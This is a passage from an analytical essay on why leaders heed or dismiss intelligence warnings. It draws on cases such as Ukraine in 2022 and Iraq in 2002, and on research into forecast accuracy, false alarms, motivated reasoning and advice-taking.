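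*Pearl Harbor and Midway* (2016) also emphasises individuals, crediting the success at Midway partly to an analyst who convinced Nimitz to trust his reading of the intelligence. Admiral Husband Kimmel, whom Nimitz replaced, might have trusted the analyst too, but he never received a comparable report.

The largest difference between the cases is that the war had already begun when Nimitz received his warning, which also weakens Levite's use of this pair. Nimitz therefore thought an attack more likely than Kimmel had and needed less certainty before acting, so he would have been more likely to act even on the same warning. He was also willing to test the analysts' conclusion, so some of the improvement in the information came from his receptivity.

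### Ukraine, 2022

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, after months of American and British warnings. Several governments received the warning at the same time, so we can compare how they assessed the same event. *Intelligence warning in the Ukraine war, Autumn 2021* (Gustafson, Lomas and Wagner, 2024) compares their assessments. An account in the Taipei Times draws on interviews with more than 100 officials and other insiders.

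| Government | Evidence it had | What it expected |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Satellite images, intercepts and other secret sources | A full invasion aimed at Kyiv |
| Britain | Most of the American material, and its own sources | The same |
| Poland | American briefings, and a good view of the troops in Belarus | A limited attack in the east, until the last two weeks |
| France | The same troop data, and American reports with many sources hidden | Pressure on Ukraine, or something short of conquest |
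| Germany | Much the same as France | No decision yet, and many possible outcomes |
| Ukraine | American and British briefings, and its own intelligence | Pressure, or at most fighting in the eastern Donbas region |

All these governments knew about the troops. Commercial satellites photographed the build-up, and France's ambassador in Kyiv said that his government had the same information about the border but disagreed about "what was in Putin's head". Washington also shared a great deal of secret material. In November 2021 Avril Haines, the director of national intelligence, briefed NATO's intelligence chiefs, and President Biden ordered officials to give allies as much as possible. But the Americans often concealed the origin of their most sensitive reports. One European foreign minister recalled that the Americans asked them to "take our word for it".

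Russia would also have needed troops at the border for a bluff, and much of the evidence that it was not bluffing was secret. The Americans had intercepted military communications about actions that made little sense without an invasion, and could see Russian plans for governing Ukraine afterwards. Outsiders could see some of the signs. Important units that had come to Belarus for an exercise in 2021 stayed there with large stocks of ammunition, and Russia moved blood supplies towards the border. Even so, the Americans were still saying in January that Putin had not decided. He did not tell even his foreign minister and spokesman the details until very late.

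French and German doubts that Russia would invade Ukraine rested largely on a belief about Putin. French military intelligence thought that conquering Ukraine would have a "monstrous cost" and that he had other options. European services also judged the Russian force too small. Even the tenth of Ukrainians whom Moscow expected to resist would have been about four million people. A British defence official thought that the French and Germans had started by asking why Putin would invade, and the British by asking why he wouldn't. Gustafson and colleagues call the French error mirror-imaging, assuming that an adversary weighs risks as one would oneself. Kent's analysts had reasoned similarly about Khrushchev in 1962.

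### Was distrust after Iraq reasonable?

Many Europeans also remembered the false intelligence behind the 2003 invasion of Iraq. John Foreman, then the British defence attaché in Moscow, called the reluctance to trust the warning "definitely a legacy of Iraq". The foreign minister who recalled the request for trust told the American secretary of state, Antony Blinken, that they had believed the Americans in 2003.

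It was sensible to trust American reports somewhat less because of this record, especially when their sources were hidden. Suppose an official thinks an invasion is 10% likely and expects the Americans to warn of 90% of real invasions. If he thinks they would also warn in 5% of harmless cases, a warning raises his estimate to 67%. If, after Iraq, he thinks they would warn in 30% of harmless cases, a warning raises his estimate to only 25%.

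American warnings about timing gave him another reason for doubt. Russia had massed troops in the spring of 2021 and then announced the end of its exercises. American officials thought an invasion likely on 20 January 2022, and Biden told allies it could come on 16 February. Bruno Kahl, who led Germany's foreign intelligence service, later said that the Americans and British had got the timing right after getting it wrong on earlier occasions.

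Even a 25% chance of a major European war justifies many inexpensive precautions. Kahl flew to Kyiv the night before the invasion and declined a place in the convoy evacuating German diplomats. Polish intelligence then had to help him leave by road. He has said he knew the dangers and had gone at the Ukrainian government's request. Distrust of American reports was no reason to discount satellite images that anyone could check.

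Iraq also doesn't explain why Poland, which is usually hawkish about Russia, doubted that a full invasion was coming. Its intelligence service saw that the troops in Belarus were mostly new recruits, short of fuel and ammunition, and took them for a diversion. The Poles changed their minds in the final two weeks, partly because of new intelligence about those troops, as a government with an honest but mistaken estimate should when it gets better information.

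### Why Kyiv did not prepare

President Volodymyr Zelensky rejected some evidence that did not depend on trusting Washington. In February, Ukraine's border guards intercepted a message from a Chechen commander in Belarus saying his men would soon be in Kyiv. According to the *Taipei Times* account, Zelensky heard the recording and remained unconvinced. Several Ukrainian sources said that his chief of staff, Andriy Yermak, had persuaded him that Russia would avoid an open invasion. Yermak often spoke to Dmitry Kozak, a senior Kremlin official, who may have reassured him sincerely because Putin had not told Kozak about the invasion plan. Other Ukrainian officials were uneasy, but one said that everyone decided it was safest to agree with the president.

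Zelensky also had reasons for inaction that did not depend on his view of Putin. He feared that a public alarm would ruin the economy and cause people to flee, and that Ukraine might then collapse without an invasion. The scare was already estimated to have cost the economy over $15 billion. France and Germany were also telling him to ignore the Americans. One general in Ukrainian military intelligence still thinks that if Zelensky had warned the public, millions would have left and the country would probably have fallen.

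That argument may justify his public reassurances, but it is a weaker defence of how little the army was allowed to do. Its commander, Valerii Zaluzhnyi, wanted martial law so that he could move troops, and Ukraine's security council refused it two days before the invasion. Large movements would have been hard to hide, so better preparation would have carried some risk of panic. But the refusal also left the army less prepared. It expected the main attack in Donbas, and the Russians at first outnumbered the defenders north of Kyiv by twelve to one. Some commanders moved units on the last evening without permission, knowing that they might face prosecution if no invasion came.

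Zelensky and Biden differed in the consequences they faced for heeding the warning, as well as in their receptivity to it. For Biden, believing the warning meant sharing secrets, planning sanctions and facing embarrassment if it proved wrong, while Zelensky, by acting on it, might have damaged the country he was trying to protect. The comparison is good evidence that Zelensky's beliefs mattered, because he rejected his own government's intercept, but it cannot show how he would have acted if he had faced the same consequences as Biden.

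### What Washington and London got wrong

The governments that foresaw the invasion misjudged what would follow. American officials expected Russia to take Kyiv within days or a couple of weeks. They and the British thought they would next be helping partisans resist an occupation. They knew a lot about Russia's plans but relied too heavily on its inflated estimates of its own forces. Gustafson and colleagues suggest that American analysts had also overcorrected for Afghanistan, where the government had collapsed faster than expected a few months earlier.

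This error affected how they responded to the warning. In November 2021 Ukraine's new defence minister, Oleksii Reznikov, asked the Pentagon for more and better weapons, but officials refused. He compared Ukraine to a neighbour with three days to live, whom people pity but do not give expensive medicine. However, the warning strengthened the case in London for sending anti-tank weapons, which proved important.

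The French had judged the toll of the war more accurately than the Americans had, but this helped to mislead them about whether the war would happen. An assessment can therefore be more accurate on one question and less accurate on another that depends on it. A government looking for reliable analysts would have favoured the Americans if it judged by the invasion, and the French if it judged by the month that followed.

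### Iraq: believing too much

Twenty years earlier, American agencies had made the opposite error. In October 2002 they stated in a National Intelligence Estimate, their formal joint assessment, that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the invasion, inspectors found neither stockpiles nor an active nuclear programme.

The estimate recorded dissents. The State Department's intelligence bureau did not think the evidence showed that Iraq was rebuilding a nuclear weapons programme. The Energy Department, which had the government's leading experts on uranium enrichment, judged that the aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy were probably for something other than enrichment. But no agency dissented from the claim that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. Much of the evidence on biological weapons came from an Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named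 Curveball, whom the CIA had not been able to question.

The WMD Commission, an official inquiry, reported in 2005 that US intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their judgements about Iraq's weapons. It blamed poor collection and analysts who relied too heavily on assumptions. The commission accepted analysts' statements that political pressure had not changed their conclusions, but conceded that they had worked in a climate that did not encourage scepticism. Its mandate did not cover how policymakers had used the intelligence.

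Paul Pillar, formerly the senior intelligence officer for the Middle East, replied in *Foreign Affairs* in 2006 that asking analysts whether anyone had openly pressured them would catch only the crudest politicisation. Analysts knew which conclusions the administration would welcome, and this could affect how they worded a judgement even if nobody gave an order. Pillar also argued that the administration had decided on war for other reasons and used intelligence to win support for it. If so, the estimate did not mislead the leaders into war, and a better one might not have stopped them.

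In *Fixing the Facts* (2011), the political scientist Joshua Rovner compares earlier American intelligence estimates on Iraq with those of 2002. The agencies became more certain in 2002, while the administration was campaigning for action. Rovner argues that leaders who have publicly committed themselves to a disputed policy have a strong incentive to make intelligence agencies appear to agree. This comparison is more informative than the analysts' denials that they were pressured, because people may not notice pressure on their own judgement and have reasons not to admit it.

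Still, other things changed before the 2002 estimate. Curveball's reports and the discovery of the tubes were new evidence, however poor, and after September 2001 analysts had reason to fear missing another threat. Foreign intelligence services, including those of governments that opposed the war, also believed that Iraq had some forbidden weapons, and American political pressure cannot easily explain their belief. Pressure better explains why the estimate expressed so little doubt than why analysts believed Iraq was armed, which is consistent with Jervis's view that it was not the main cause.

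Iraq also complicates the advice to take alarming minority views more seriously, because the dissenters there were less alarmed than the majority. In the dispute over the aluminium tubes, they were also the specialists. A leader who asked which agency knew most about uranium enrichment, rather than how many agencies agreed, would have had reason to doubt the majority view.

### The same leaders, before and after

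Uri Bar-Joseph and the political scientist Rose McDermott compare three pairs of cases in *Intelligence Success and Failure* (2017). In each pair, a country failed to anticipate one attack but soon afterwards coped with another. Stalin dismissed warnings of Germany's invasion in June 1941, but the Soviet Union made better use of intelligence in the battle for Moscow that autumn. Israel did not expect Egypt's attack on 6 October 1973 but was ready for Egypt's second offensive the following week. The third pair comes from the Korean War.

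Bar-Joseph and McDermott attribute the failures mainly to the psychology of a few people in key positions, who had personal motives to hold on to a belief. The successes came after those people had learned from the shock or others had gained influence. Comparing a failure with a later success in the same country has an advantage over studying a single disaster, because much of the intelligence system stays the same while the result changes.

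But these pairs have the same weakness as the comparison between Pearl Harbor and Midway. By the autumn of 1941 Stalin did not need to be receptive to believe that Germany was hostile, and by the second week of October 1973 no Israeli had to decide whether mobilising would provoke a war. Leaders may have judged better because they had become more receptive or because the question had become easier. This objection applies less to Korea, where American commanders were already fighting when they misjudged China's intervention in late 1950. But they were not yet at war with China, so they still had to judge whether a new enemy would enter.

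### Advisory institutions in 152 countries

In *Leaders, Bureaucracy, and Miscalculation in International Crisis*, the political scientist Tyler Jost moves from pairs of cases to statistics, comparing how governments organise the diplomats, officers and intelligence officials who advise a leader. His book on the subject, *Bureaucracies at War* (2024), uses data on 152 countries from 1946 to 2015. Mastro (2025) reviews the book in *Uncertainty and Miscalculation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making*.

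Jost classifies institutions by whether officials can get information to the leader and whether they share it with each other. In integrated institutions, officials do both. In siloed ones, each department reports to the leader, but departments do not check one another's advice. Fragmented institutions largely exclude officials from the decision, which also gives them little reason to look for relevant information. Jost also mentions a rare dictatorial type.

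He measures performance by whether a state achieved its goals in an international crisis. States with integrated institutions achieved their goals more often than the others, and the type of institution predicted performance better than whether the country was a democracy. This counts against the view that organisation makes little difference to leaders' judgement. It also supports the idea that some leaders miscalculate because information already inside the government does not reach them.

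However, leaders do not choose these institutions at random. Well-informed officials with access can embarrass a leader or even help to remove him, so a leader who distrusts them has a reason to keep them apart. Such a leader might also be more reckless or less secure, and so do badly under any arrangement. Jost's case studies help with this problem because they follow changes within countries. President Eisenhower used an integrated National Security Council during the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1958, while President Johnson relied on informal Tuesday lunches as he escalated in Vietnam. India moved in the other direction. Prime Minister Nehru had marginalised his defence advisers before the 1962 war with China, and decades later the country created a council that helped it avoid some missteps in a crisis with Pakistan. Still, Eisenhower and Johnson differed in other ways besides how they organised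 their advice.

Mastro mainly objects that the case studies treat the officials' information as clearer than it was. Departments and individuals can read the same incomplete evidence differently, and a leader may misread even good advice. She cites Keren Yarhi-Milo's research, which found that leaders give more weight to vivid personal impressions, such as those from face-to-face meetings, while intelligence agencies give more to indicators within their expertise, such as military capabilities. Better communication channels would not remove this difference in how leaders and agencies weigh evidence.

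Jost's measure also covers more than missed warnings. A state can fail to achieve its goals after knowingly taking a risk, or succeed through luck after ignoring good advice. His result is therefore better evidence about how governments should organise advice than about how often leaders dismiss sound warnings.

### Three cases with different grades

Ikani applies her five grades to three more surprises: the Covid-19 pandemic in the United Kingdom, Russian interference in the 2016 American election, and, for the European Union, Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014. She uses 23 public records, including inquiry reports and leaked documents, to trace who received which warning and when.

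| Case | Analysis | Process | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covid-19, United Kingdom | Significant failure | Complete failure | Significant failure |
| Election interference, United States | Full success | Significant failure | Moderate success/failure |
| Crimea, European Union | Moderate success/failure | Near success | Significant failure |

Britain had mainly expected an influenza pandemic. Its 2018 risk assessment rated the impact of pandemic influenza at five out of five and that of newly identified infectious diseases at three. Its plans were therefore designed for influenza, for which antiviral drugs existed and which spreads less often than Covid-19 from people without symptoms. This preconception was built into the plans years before Boris Johnson, the prime minister, had to respond to Covid-19. Exercises in 2016 had also found the country unprepared for a severe pandemic. When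 Covid-19 arrived, government bodies shared data badly, and ministers delayed measures partly out of concern for the economy.

In the American case, the main problem was passing the warning on. Dutch intelligence had penetrated a Russian hacking group and told the Americans in 2015 about the group's intrusion into the Democratic National Committee, the party's governing body. An FBI agent telephoned the committee that September, and the switchboard transferred him to a general help desk. An employee who later spoke to him doubted he was from the FBI and wrote an unalarming memo. The committee did not cooperate fully until June 2016, and WikiLeaks published its emails the next month. The White House did not receive the CIA's briefing on Putin's aims until August, and officials then debated their options without settling on one.

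Ikani's grade of full success for the American analysis seems generous. The agencies identified the hackers early, but governments often steal political information without publishing it, so warning that Russia had entered the network was different from warning that it would use the stolen emails to influence the election. If the agencies did not recognise that danger until 2016, part of the apparent failure of communication was a failure of analysis.

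In October 2013, before Russia annexed Crimea, the EU's delegation in Moscow warned that Russia might use the peninsula to retaliate if Ukraine signed an agreement with the EU. The EU consulate there reported troop movements early in 2014, and the Polish and Swedish foreign ministers repeatedly warned their colleagues about Russia. Others dismissed the two ministers as hawks, and several countries had economic ties with Russia to protect. Ikani attributes the political failure to preconceptions, bias and these economic interests.

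She also reports that only 14% of 905 international relations scholars polled just before the intervention thought annexation was likely. Most of them had no gas contracts to protect and no ministerial colleagues whose views they could discount, yet they made the same mistake. This weakens the argument that economic interests were the main cause, though the scholars may have shared the ministers' belief that European states no longer seized territory by force. They also had not seen the consulate's reports, so the poll cannot show what an impartial reader of the EU's evidence would have concluded.

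Ikani chose the cases partly because they were well documented and showed different mixtures of success and failure, and she does not intend them for comparison. All three were surprises that caused serious harm, so a count of which stage failed most often would reflect her selection more than how warnings fail in general.

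## Measurements and experiments

Case studies usually start from a disaster and work back to the warnings. Some researchers instead collect all the forecasts an intelligence unit made, or all the warnings a weather service issued, and count how many proved right. Others run experiments in which they give many people the same evidence and change one thing, such as who delivers it. Both methods include the ordinary occasions that inquiries into disasters leave out, but most of the decisions they cover are much less important than whether to mobilise an army.

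### Scoring an intelligence unit

From March 2005 to December 2011, analysts covering the Middle East and Africa for Canada's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat gave most of their forecasts a numerical probability, which appeared only in internal versions of their reports. One forecast was a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) scored 1,514 of these forecasts, made by 15 analysts. Two experts from outside the analysts' division determined what had happened.

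The study used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Someone who answered 50% every time would score 0.25. The Canadian average was 0.074.

A low average can come from skill or from easy questions, so Mandel and Barnes split the score into parts:

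Brier score = variance − discrimination + calibration error

Variance measures how uncertain the outcomes were. It is the share of events that happened multiplied by the share that did not, and here it was 0.240. Discrimination measures how well the forecasts separated the events that happened from those that did not. It was 0.182, or 76% of the variance. Calibration error measures how far the stated probabilities were from the actual frequencies. It is zero when events happen as often as forecast, for example when 75% of the events that analysts call 75% likely happen. It was 0.016, and 0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016 gives 0.074.

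Of these parts, discrimination is closest to information quality, although it also reflects the analysts' skill in reading the information. About 94% of the forecasts were on the correct side of 50%. If we assume bell curves, as the decision model does, the study's overall measure of discrimination corresponds to a d′ of about 2.2. Senior analysts discriminated somewhat better than junior ones.

The analysts were also underconfident, meaning their probabilities were too close to 50%. The correction that best fitted their record turns a forecast of 75% into about 92%, and one of 10% into just under 1%. They were more underconfident on harder questions and on those that mattered more to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes suggest that analysts become cautious when they must defend their work to managers and sceptical readers.

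They consider underconfidence a lesser fault than overconfidence. That is usually true, but underconfidence can cause trouble in a warning system. A leader with an action threshold of 5% who took this unit's 10% forecasts at face value would act on all of them, although hardly any of the events would happen. A leader who noticed this might start ignoring such forecasts, including the rare one that was right.

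Mandel and Barnes left out forecasts without a number, about 16% of the total, because words such as "could" and "might" were too vague to convert into a number. They also left out about 20% of the numerical forecasts because their outcomes were unclear. They checked each exclusion by adding the missing forecasts back with middling values, and the Brier score rose no higher than 0.097, so the exclusions do not explain the unit's accuracy. But the main result does not cover forecasts that use words like "could" and "might", and many failed warnings are worded that way.

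### Routine questions and rare surprises

The psychologist Philip Tetlock had earlier found that political experts forecast badly. In *Judging political judgment*, a reply to the Canadian study, Tetlock and Mellers (2014) warned against comparing the two results. Tetlock's experts had often looked five or more years ahead, while 96% of the Canadian forecasts covered less than a year. More than half of the Canadian forecasts scored a near-perfect 0 or 0.01, which suggests that many of the questions were easy. Experts had rated 55% of the questions as "harder", but they knew the outcomes when they did so, and it was unclear what the questions were being compared with.

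Tetlock and Mellers also question whether an outcome shows who was right. Suppose an analyst gives a high probability to a deadly clash between Chinese and Japanese forces by a certain date, and none occurs. The analyst scores badly, even if the two sides were so close to fighting that one nervous junior officer could have started it.

Their most important objection for the study of warning is that the Brier score treats overestimating and underestimating a danger as equally bad. Suppose an agency considers 100 possible attacks, of which one happens. One forecaster gives each a probability of 1% and scores 0.0099. Another gives 30% to ten of them, including the real one, and 1% to the rest, and gets a worse score of 0.0131. But a leader who acts on any probability of 5% or more would act on ten of her forecasts and none of his. If a justified action gains 19 and a needless one loses 1, as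 in the decision model, the leader gains 10 by following her and nothing by following him.

If the Canadian analysts could tell rare attacks from harmless events as well as they did on routine questions, with a d′ of 2.2, and raised false alarms in 1% of harmless cases, they would catch only about 45% of attacks. They would probably do worse against an enemy who was trying to deceive them. Their good record on routine questions is therefore compatible with Levite's claim that the victims of surprise attacks lacked adequate warning.

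Mandel and Barnes (2018), in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, later examined 3,622 forecasts and could score 2,013 of them, all expressed in words such as "likely". They again found good discrimination, good calibration and underconfidence, and no support for the idea that easy topics explained the accuracy. The key judgements, which reports highlight for readers, were also forecast well. This partly answers the objection, but an important question can still concern a fairly ordinary event.

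American records are less consistent. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) describes two studies. Nicholas Miller scored 199 judgements about nuclear proliferation from National Intelligence Estimates and found that they were quite overconfident at first but improved over the years. Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner scored 99 forecasts by American analysts and found overconfidence on some subjects, underconfidence on others, and poor calibration overall.

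*The Effect of Analytical Rigor on Accuracy of Intelligence Forecasts* (Manger and van der Weide, 2025) examined 105 assessments by Dutch military analysts in training, from 2018 to 2023, to see whether following the standard rules of good analysis led to better forecasts. More rigorous assessments tended to make more successful predictions, but rigour was only weakly linked to the precision of the probabilities. Many trainees had answered 50–50, and their assessments were less rigorous than those with successful predictions. A leader learns little from being told that an attack is as likely as not, unless the earlier estimate was much lower.

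Agencies could produce more of these records, but *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) notes that most intelligence organisations do not track their accuracy and so do not know their own biases. The units that let outsiders score them may also be more accurate than average.

### Officials who are too sure

Friedman's study tested the people who read intelligence as well as those who write it. He surveyed 1,894 officials from more than 40 NATO members and partner countries, mostly at military colleges where attendance is a step towards senior rank. In most classes, more than 90% of the students took part. Each official read 30 to 40 statements and estimated the chance that each was true. One statement was that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Together the officials made 63,130 judgements.

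When the officials gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true only 57% of the time. When they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, and 68% of them would have done better by answering 50% to everything. The statements they thought more likely were more often true, but their excessive certainty cancelled out the benefit of this knowledge. Military and civilian officials were both overconfident, as were Americans and non-Americans.

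The officials answered quickly, from intuition, and knew that their answers would have no consequences. The Canadian analysts wrote about their own subjects, consulted colleagues and had managers review their forecasts. These differences may explain why the officials were overconfident and the analysts underconfident. The difficulty of the questions may also matter, since people are usually more overconfident on hard questions. Researchers writing surveys tend to avoid statements with obvious answers, which makes their questions harder. However, the Canadians were more underconfident on their harder questions, so difficulty is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

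Friedman also found that officials were biased towards believing whichever statement they were given. For some questions, he randomly gave half the officials a statement and the other half its opposite. For example, half estimated the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and half estimated the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The two groups' average estimates should add up to 100%, but across 280 such questions the total averaged 110%, and it exceeded 100% for 244 of them.

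Whether this makes leaders too ready to believe warnings depends on the question they are asked. An official considering whether Hamas is about to attack may overestimate the chance of an attack, while one considering whether Hamas is deterred may overestimate the chance that it is. Friedman recommends weighing several possibilities together. His finding fits the preconception explanation if the leader's belief determines which question people ask.

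Friedman told a random group at the start of the survey that earlier participants had been overconfident, and showed them the evidence, which took about two minutes to read. This brief training improved their average Brier score to 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the others, and nearly all of the improvement came from making less extreme estimates. But even the trained group did worse than someone who answered 50% every time, and because each person took only one survey, nobody knows whether the effect lasted. In a warning system, moving every estimate towards 50% would also overstate the probability of many threats that are very unlikely.

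### What false alarms do to the next warning

Betts and others worry that repeated false alarms make people ignore a real one. Tornado warnings in the United States offer a large test of this, because about three-quarters of them are false alarms. Researchers usually measure false alarms by the false-alarm ratio, the share of warnings not followed by a tornado. This differs from the false-alarm rate in the decision model, which is the share of harmless cases that set off a warning.

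Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different false-alarm ratios, adjusting for other differences. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, they estimated 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries. They measured casualties rather than whether anyone ignored a warning, and areas with many false alarms may also differ in ways they did not adjust for.

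Surveys that ask people what they did have produced conflicting results. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, interviewed residents within a month of a severe storm and asked whether they had taken shelter or other precautions. A county's false-alarm ratio predicted how its residents behaved, but it did not predict how common they thought false alarms were. Residents may respond to past experience without knowing how common false alarms are, or something else about the county may affect both the ratio and their behaviour.

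Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, likewise found that people did not know their county's false-alarm ratio. But in their four surveys in the south-eastern states, with 4,162 participants in all, the actual ratio did not predict whether people took protective action. Those who thought false alarms were more common were more likely to act, which is the reverse of the cry-wolf effect. Perhaps people who take tornadoes seriously also notice more false alarms. The studies differ in region and method, so it is hard to say which is closer to the truth, and the size of the effect remains very uncertain.

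A government leader may be more sensitive to false alarms than these households. Israel's ministers and generals all knew what the alert of May 1973 had cost and who had asked for it, whereas nobody tells the public when a tornado warning proves false. But a leader can also ask why an alarm was false. If troops did mass and then withdrew, the leader has less reason to distrust the source than if someone had invented the report.

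Simmons and Sutter also estimated that false alarms and shorter notice had effects of similar size on casualties. They concluded that the National Weather Service could not save lives simply by issuing more warnings and accepting more false alarms, or by issuing fewer. The service later issued fewer. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that forecasters had raised their threshold for warning without becoming more skilful, so they missed more tornadoes. In the decision model's terms, they had moved the cutoff while the quality of the information stayed the same.

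### Politicians reading a simple table

Experiments can test whether a person's beliefs cause them to misread evidence, which case studies can only infer. In *Role of Evidence in Politics*, Baekgaard, Christensen, Dahlmann and colleagues (2019) invited all 2,445 of Denmark's city councillors to take a survey, and 954 did. The councillors first gave their views on whether public bodies or private companies provide better services, a question that divides Danish local politics.

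Later in the survey, some of the councillors saw invented figures for two schools. At one, 107 parents were satisfied and 32 dissatisfied. At the other, 47 were satisfied and 9 dissatisfied. The first school has more satisfied parents, but the second is better on this evidence because a larger share of its parents are satisfied, 84% against 77%. Some tables labelled the schools only A and B, while others labelled one public and the other private, and the researchers varied which of the two did better. Other councillors saw similar tables about road maintenance.

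When the tables used neutral names, 73% to 77% of the councillors chose correctly, and their views on public services made no significant difference. When the tables identified the suppliers as public or private, an estimated 84% to 98% of the councillors whose views most strongly favoured the better-performing supplier chose correctly, compared with 38% to 61% of those with the most opposed views. The effect of councillors' views was statistically significant in three of the four comparisons and was in the same direction in the fourth.

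The councillors resemble leader C in the decision model, who misreads the strength of a report, more than leader B, who reads it correctly but starts from a low probability. A quick look at the larger numbers in the table gives the wrong answer. Someone who likes that answer may stop there, while someone who dislikes it has a reason to work out the percentages. The researchers concede that some councillors may also have factored in their existing beliefs about public and private services, as B would. They think this less likely, because the question asked for a judgement based only on the table.

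Another experiment in the same survey tested whether more evidence would reduce the influence of prior attitudes, as the researchers expected. Councillors saw figures for two rehabilitation providers, covering one, three or five kinds of treatment. The same provider did better on every kind, by about the same margin. The extra figures did not reduce the influence of prior attitudes. When the private provider did better, the gap in the share of correct answers between councillors at the two extremes of opinion grew from 28 percentage points with one kind of treatment to 50 with five.

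This result is tentative, because only one of the four tests of the effect among politicians was significant. Most of the growth in the influence of attitudes came from councillors who liked the correct answer and found it more often when they had more evidence to read. Those who disliked it did about as badly with more evidence as with less. Among 1,006 Danish citizens who took the same tests, extra evidence did not significantly change the influence of attitudes.

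*Politicians reject evidence that conflicts with their beliefs*, the team's account for general readers in Good Authority, makes a stronger claim. It reports that more evidence increased the influence of politicians' attitudes, and that the citizens' results were roughly the same. The citizens did show roughly the same basic bias, but adding evidence affected them differently. The study supports only the narrower conclusion that more evidence of the same kind did not help. This still matters for warnings, because an analyst whose first report fails to persuade often sends more like it.

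Asking politicians to justify themselves may not help either. *Motivated reasoning and policy information* describes experiments in which Danish local politicians and members of the public evaluated providers of schools and elder care. Some of them knew they would have to give reasons. The politicians were harder to correct than the public, and when they had to justify their evaluations, they relied more on their political attitudes and made more mistakes. This contrasts with Mandel and Barnes's suggestion that accountability made intelligence analysts careful. Analysts have to satisfy sceptical readers with different views, whereas politicians are used to defending positions their supporters already know. A leader who has publicly committed to a policy is probably closer to the politician.

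### Power and advice

The councillors had evidence to read but no adviser. *The Detrimental Effects of Power on Confidence, Advice Taking, and Accuracy* (See, Morrison, Rothman and Soll, 2011) examined how people use advice. In a survey, working professionals rated their own power and confidence, and their co-workers rated how far they took advice. Those who reported more power were rated as taking less advice. In a second study, participants who reported more power and confidence also gave less weight to advice on an estimation task.

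These two studies cannot show that power caused the difference, because confident people who ignore advice may be more likely to get promoted. The researchers therefore ran two experiments in which they varied how powerful participants felt. Participants who felt more powerful again gave less weight to advice, and their greater confidence in their own judgement helped explain this. In the last experiment their final answers were also less accurate, so their extra confidence was not justified.

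Suppose a leader and an adviser are equally accurate and their errors are unrelated. Averaging their estimates reduces the leader's typical error by about 29%, but giving the adviser's estimate a weight of only 10% reduces it by about 9%. A leader who knows more than the adviser should give the advice less than half the weight.

Tost, Gino and Larrick found a similar effect in *Power, Competitiveness, and Advice Taking* (2012), and also varied the adviser's expertise. People who felt little power, or an ordinary amount, gave more weight to experts than to novices. People who felt powerful discounted both, and so lost the benefit of having an expert. The effect came partly from a feeling of competition with the adviser. Powerful participants gave more weight to experts when the researchers encouraged them to feel cooperative.

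These experiments make participants feel powerful for a few minutes, while a minister or chief executive has usually held power for years. Long experience might increase the effect, or it might teach a leader which advisers to trust. The participants were also estimating quantities and lost nothing by accepting a better number, whereas a leader who accepts a warning may have to give up a plan.

### Who brings the bad news

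Research on computer projects comes closer to that situation. Many such projects continue long after someone inside the organisation has reported that they are failing. Researchers call a decision-maker's failure to hear or act on such a report the "deaf effect".

In *The Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting in Information Systems Projects* (2006), Cuellar, Keil and Johnson asked participants to play a manager deciding whether to continue a project after receiving bad news about it. They varied the messenger's credibility and whether reporting problems was part of the messenger's job. Participants considered the report more relevant when the messenger was credible and when reporting was part of the messenger's job, and those who saw it as relevant were less inclined to continue the project.

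A manager has some reason to give more weight to a credible source, so that part of the result may not be a bias. The messenger's formal role is less obviously relevant. An engineer who risks her position to report a fault outside her own area may deserve more weight than an auditor who has to write a report every month, but a manager who judges by formal role would give her less.

In *Collaborative Partner or Opponent* (2016), Nuijten, Keil and Commandeur studied how the relationship between the person giving a warning and the person receiving it affects the response. Participants imagined that they were in charge of a risky project and received a warning from an internal auditor. The scenario presented the auditor either as a partner who wanted the project to succeed or as an opponent. Participants found the same warning more relevant, thought the risk greater and were less willing to continue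 when the auditor was presented as a partner.

Netanyahu's apparent distrust of his intelligence chiefs fits this finding. The finding also suggests a problem for independent evaluators. Their distance from a project makes them less likely to share its leaders' beliefs, but may also lead those leaders to see them as opponents. Evaluators who become trusted partners may find it harder to recommend cancelling the project.

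Neither experiment shows how often managers are wrong to continue. Participants read a short scenario in which the bad news was prominent, whereas real managers receive many complaints and alarming reports about any large project, including those that succeed. The experiments show what makes a warning more persuasive, but the same factors do not always make it more likely to be true.

### Appointed critics and sincere ones

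An organisation whose leaders discount messengers they see as opponents might appoint someone to disagree. *Effects of Devil's Advocacy and Dialectical Inquiry on Decision Making* (Schwenk, 1990) combined the results of earlier experiments on this practice. Decision-makers who received an expert's recommendation made better decisions when a devil's advocate criticised it than when nobody challenged it. Dialectical inquiry, in which two sides argue for opposing plans, showed no clear advantage over the unchallenged recommendation.

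This counts against Betts's view that colleagues will discount an appointed critic. But in most of the experiments, people dealt just once with a business problem that had a known solution, so the experiments did not test his objection to using such a critic routinely.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers compared appointed critics with sincere ones in *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001). Groups discussed a problem with someone who disagreed with the majority. In some groups the dissenter seemed to hold the minority view, while in others the experimenters had openly asked the person to argue for it. The sincere dissenter led people to produce more and better solutions. The appointed critic did worse even when the group knew he privately agreed with the position he defended, so the assignment seems to have weakened the argument.

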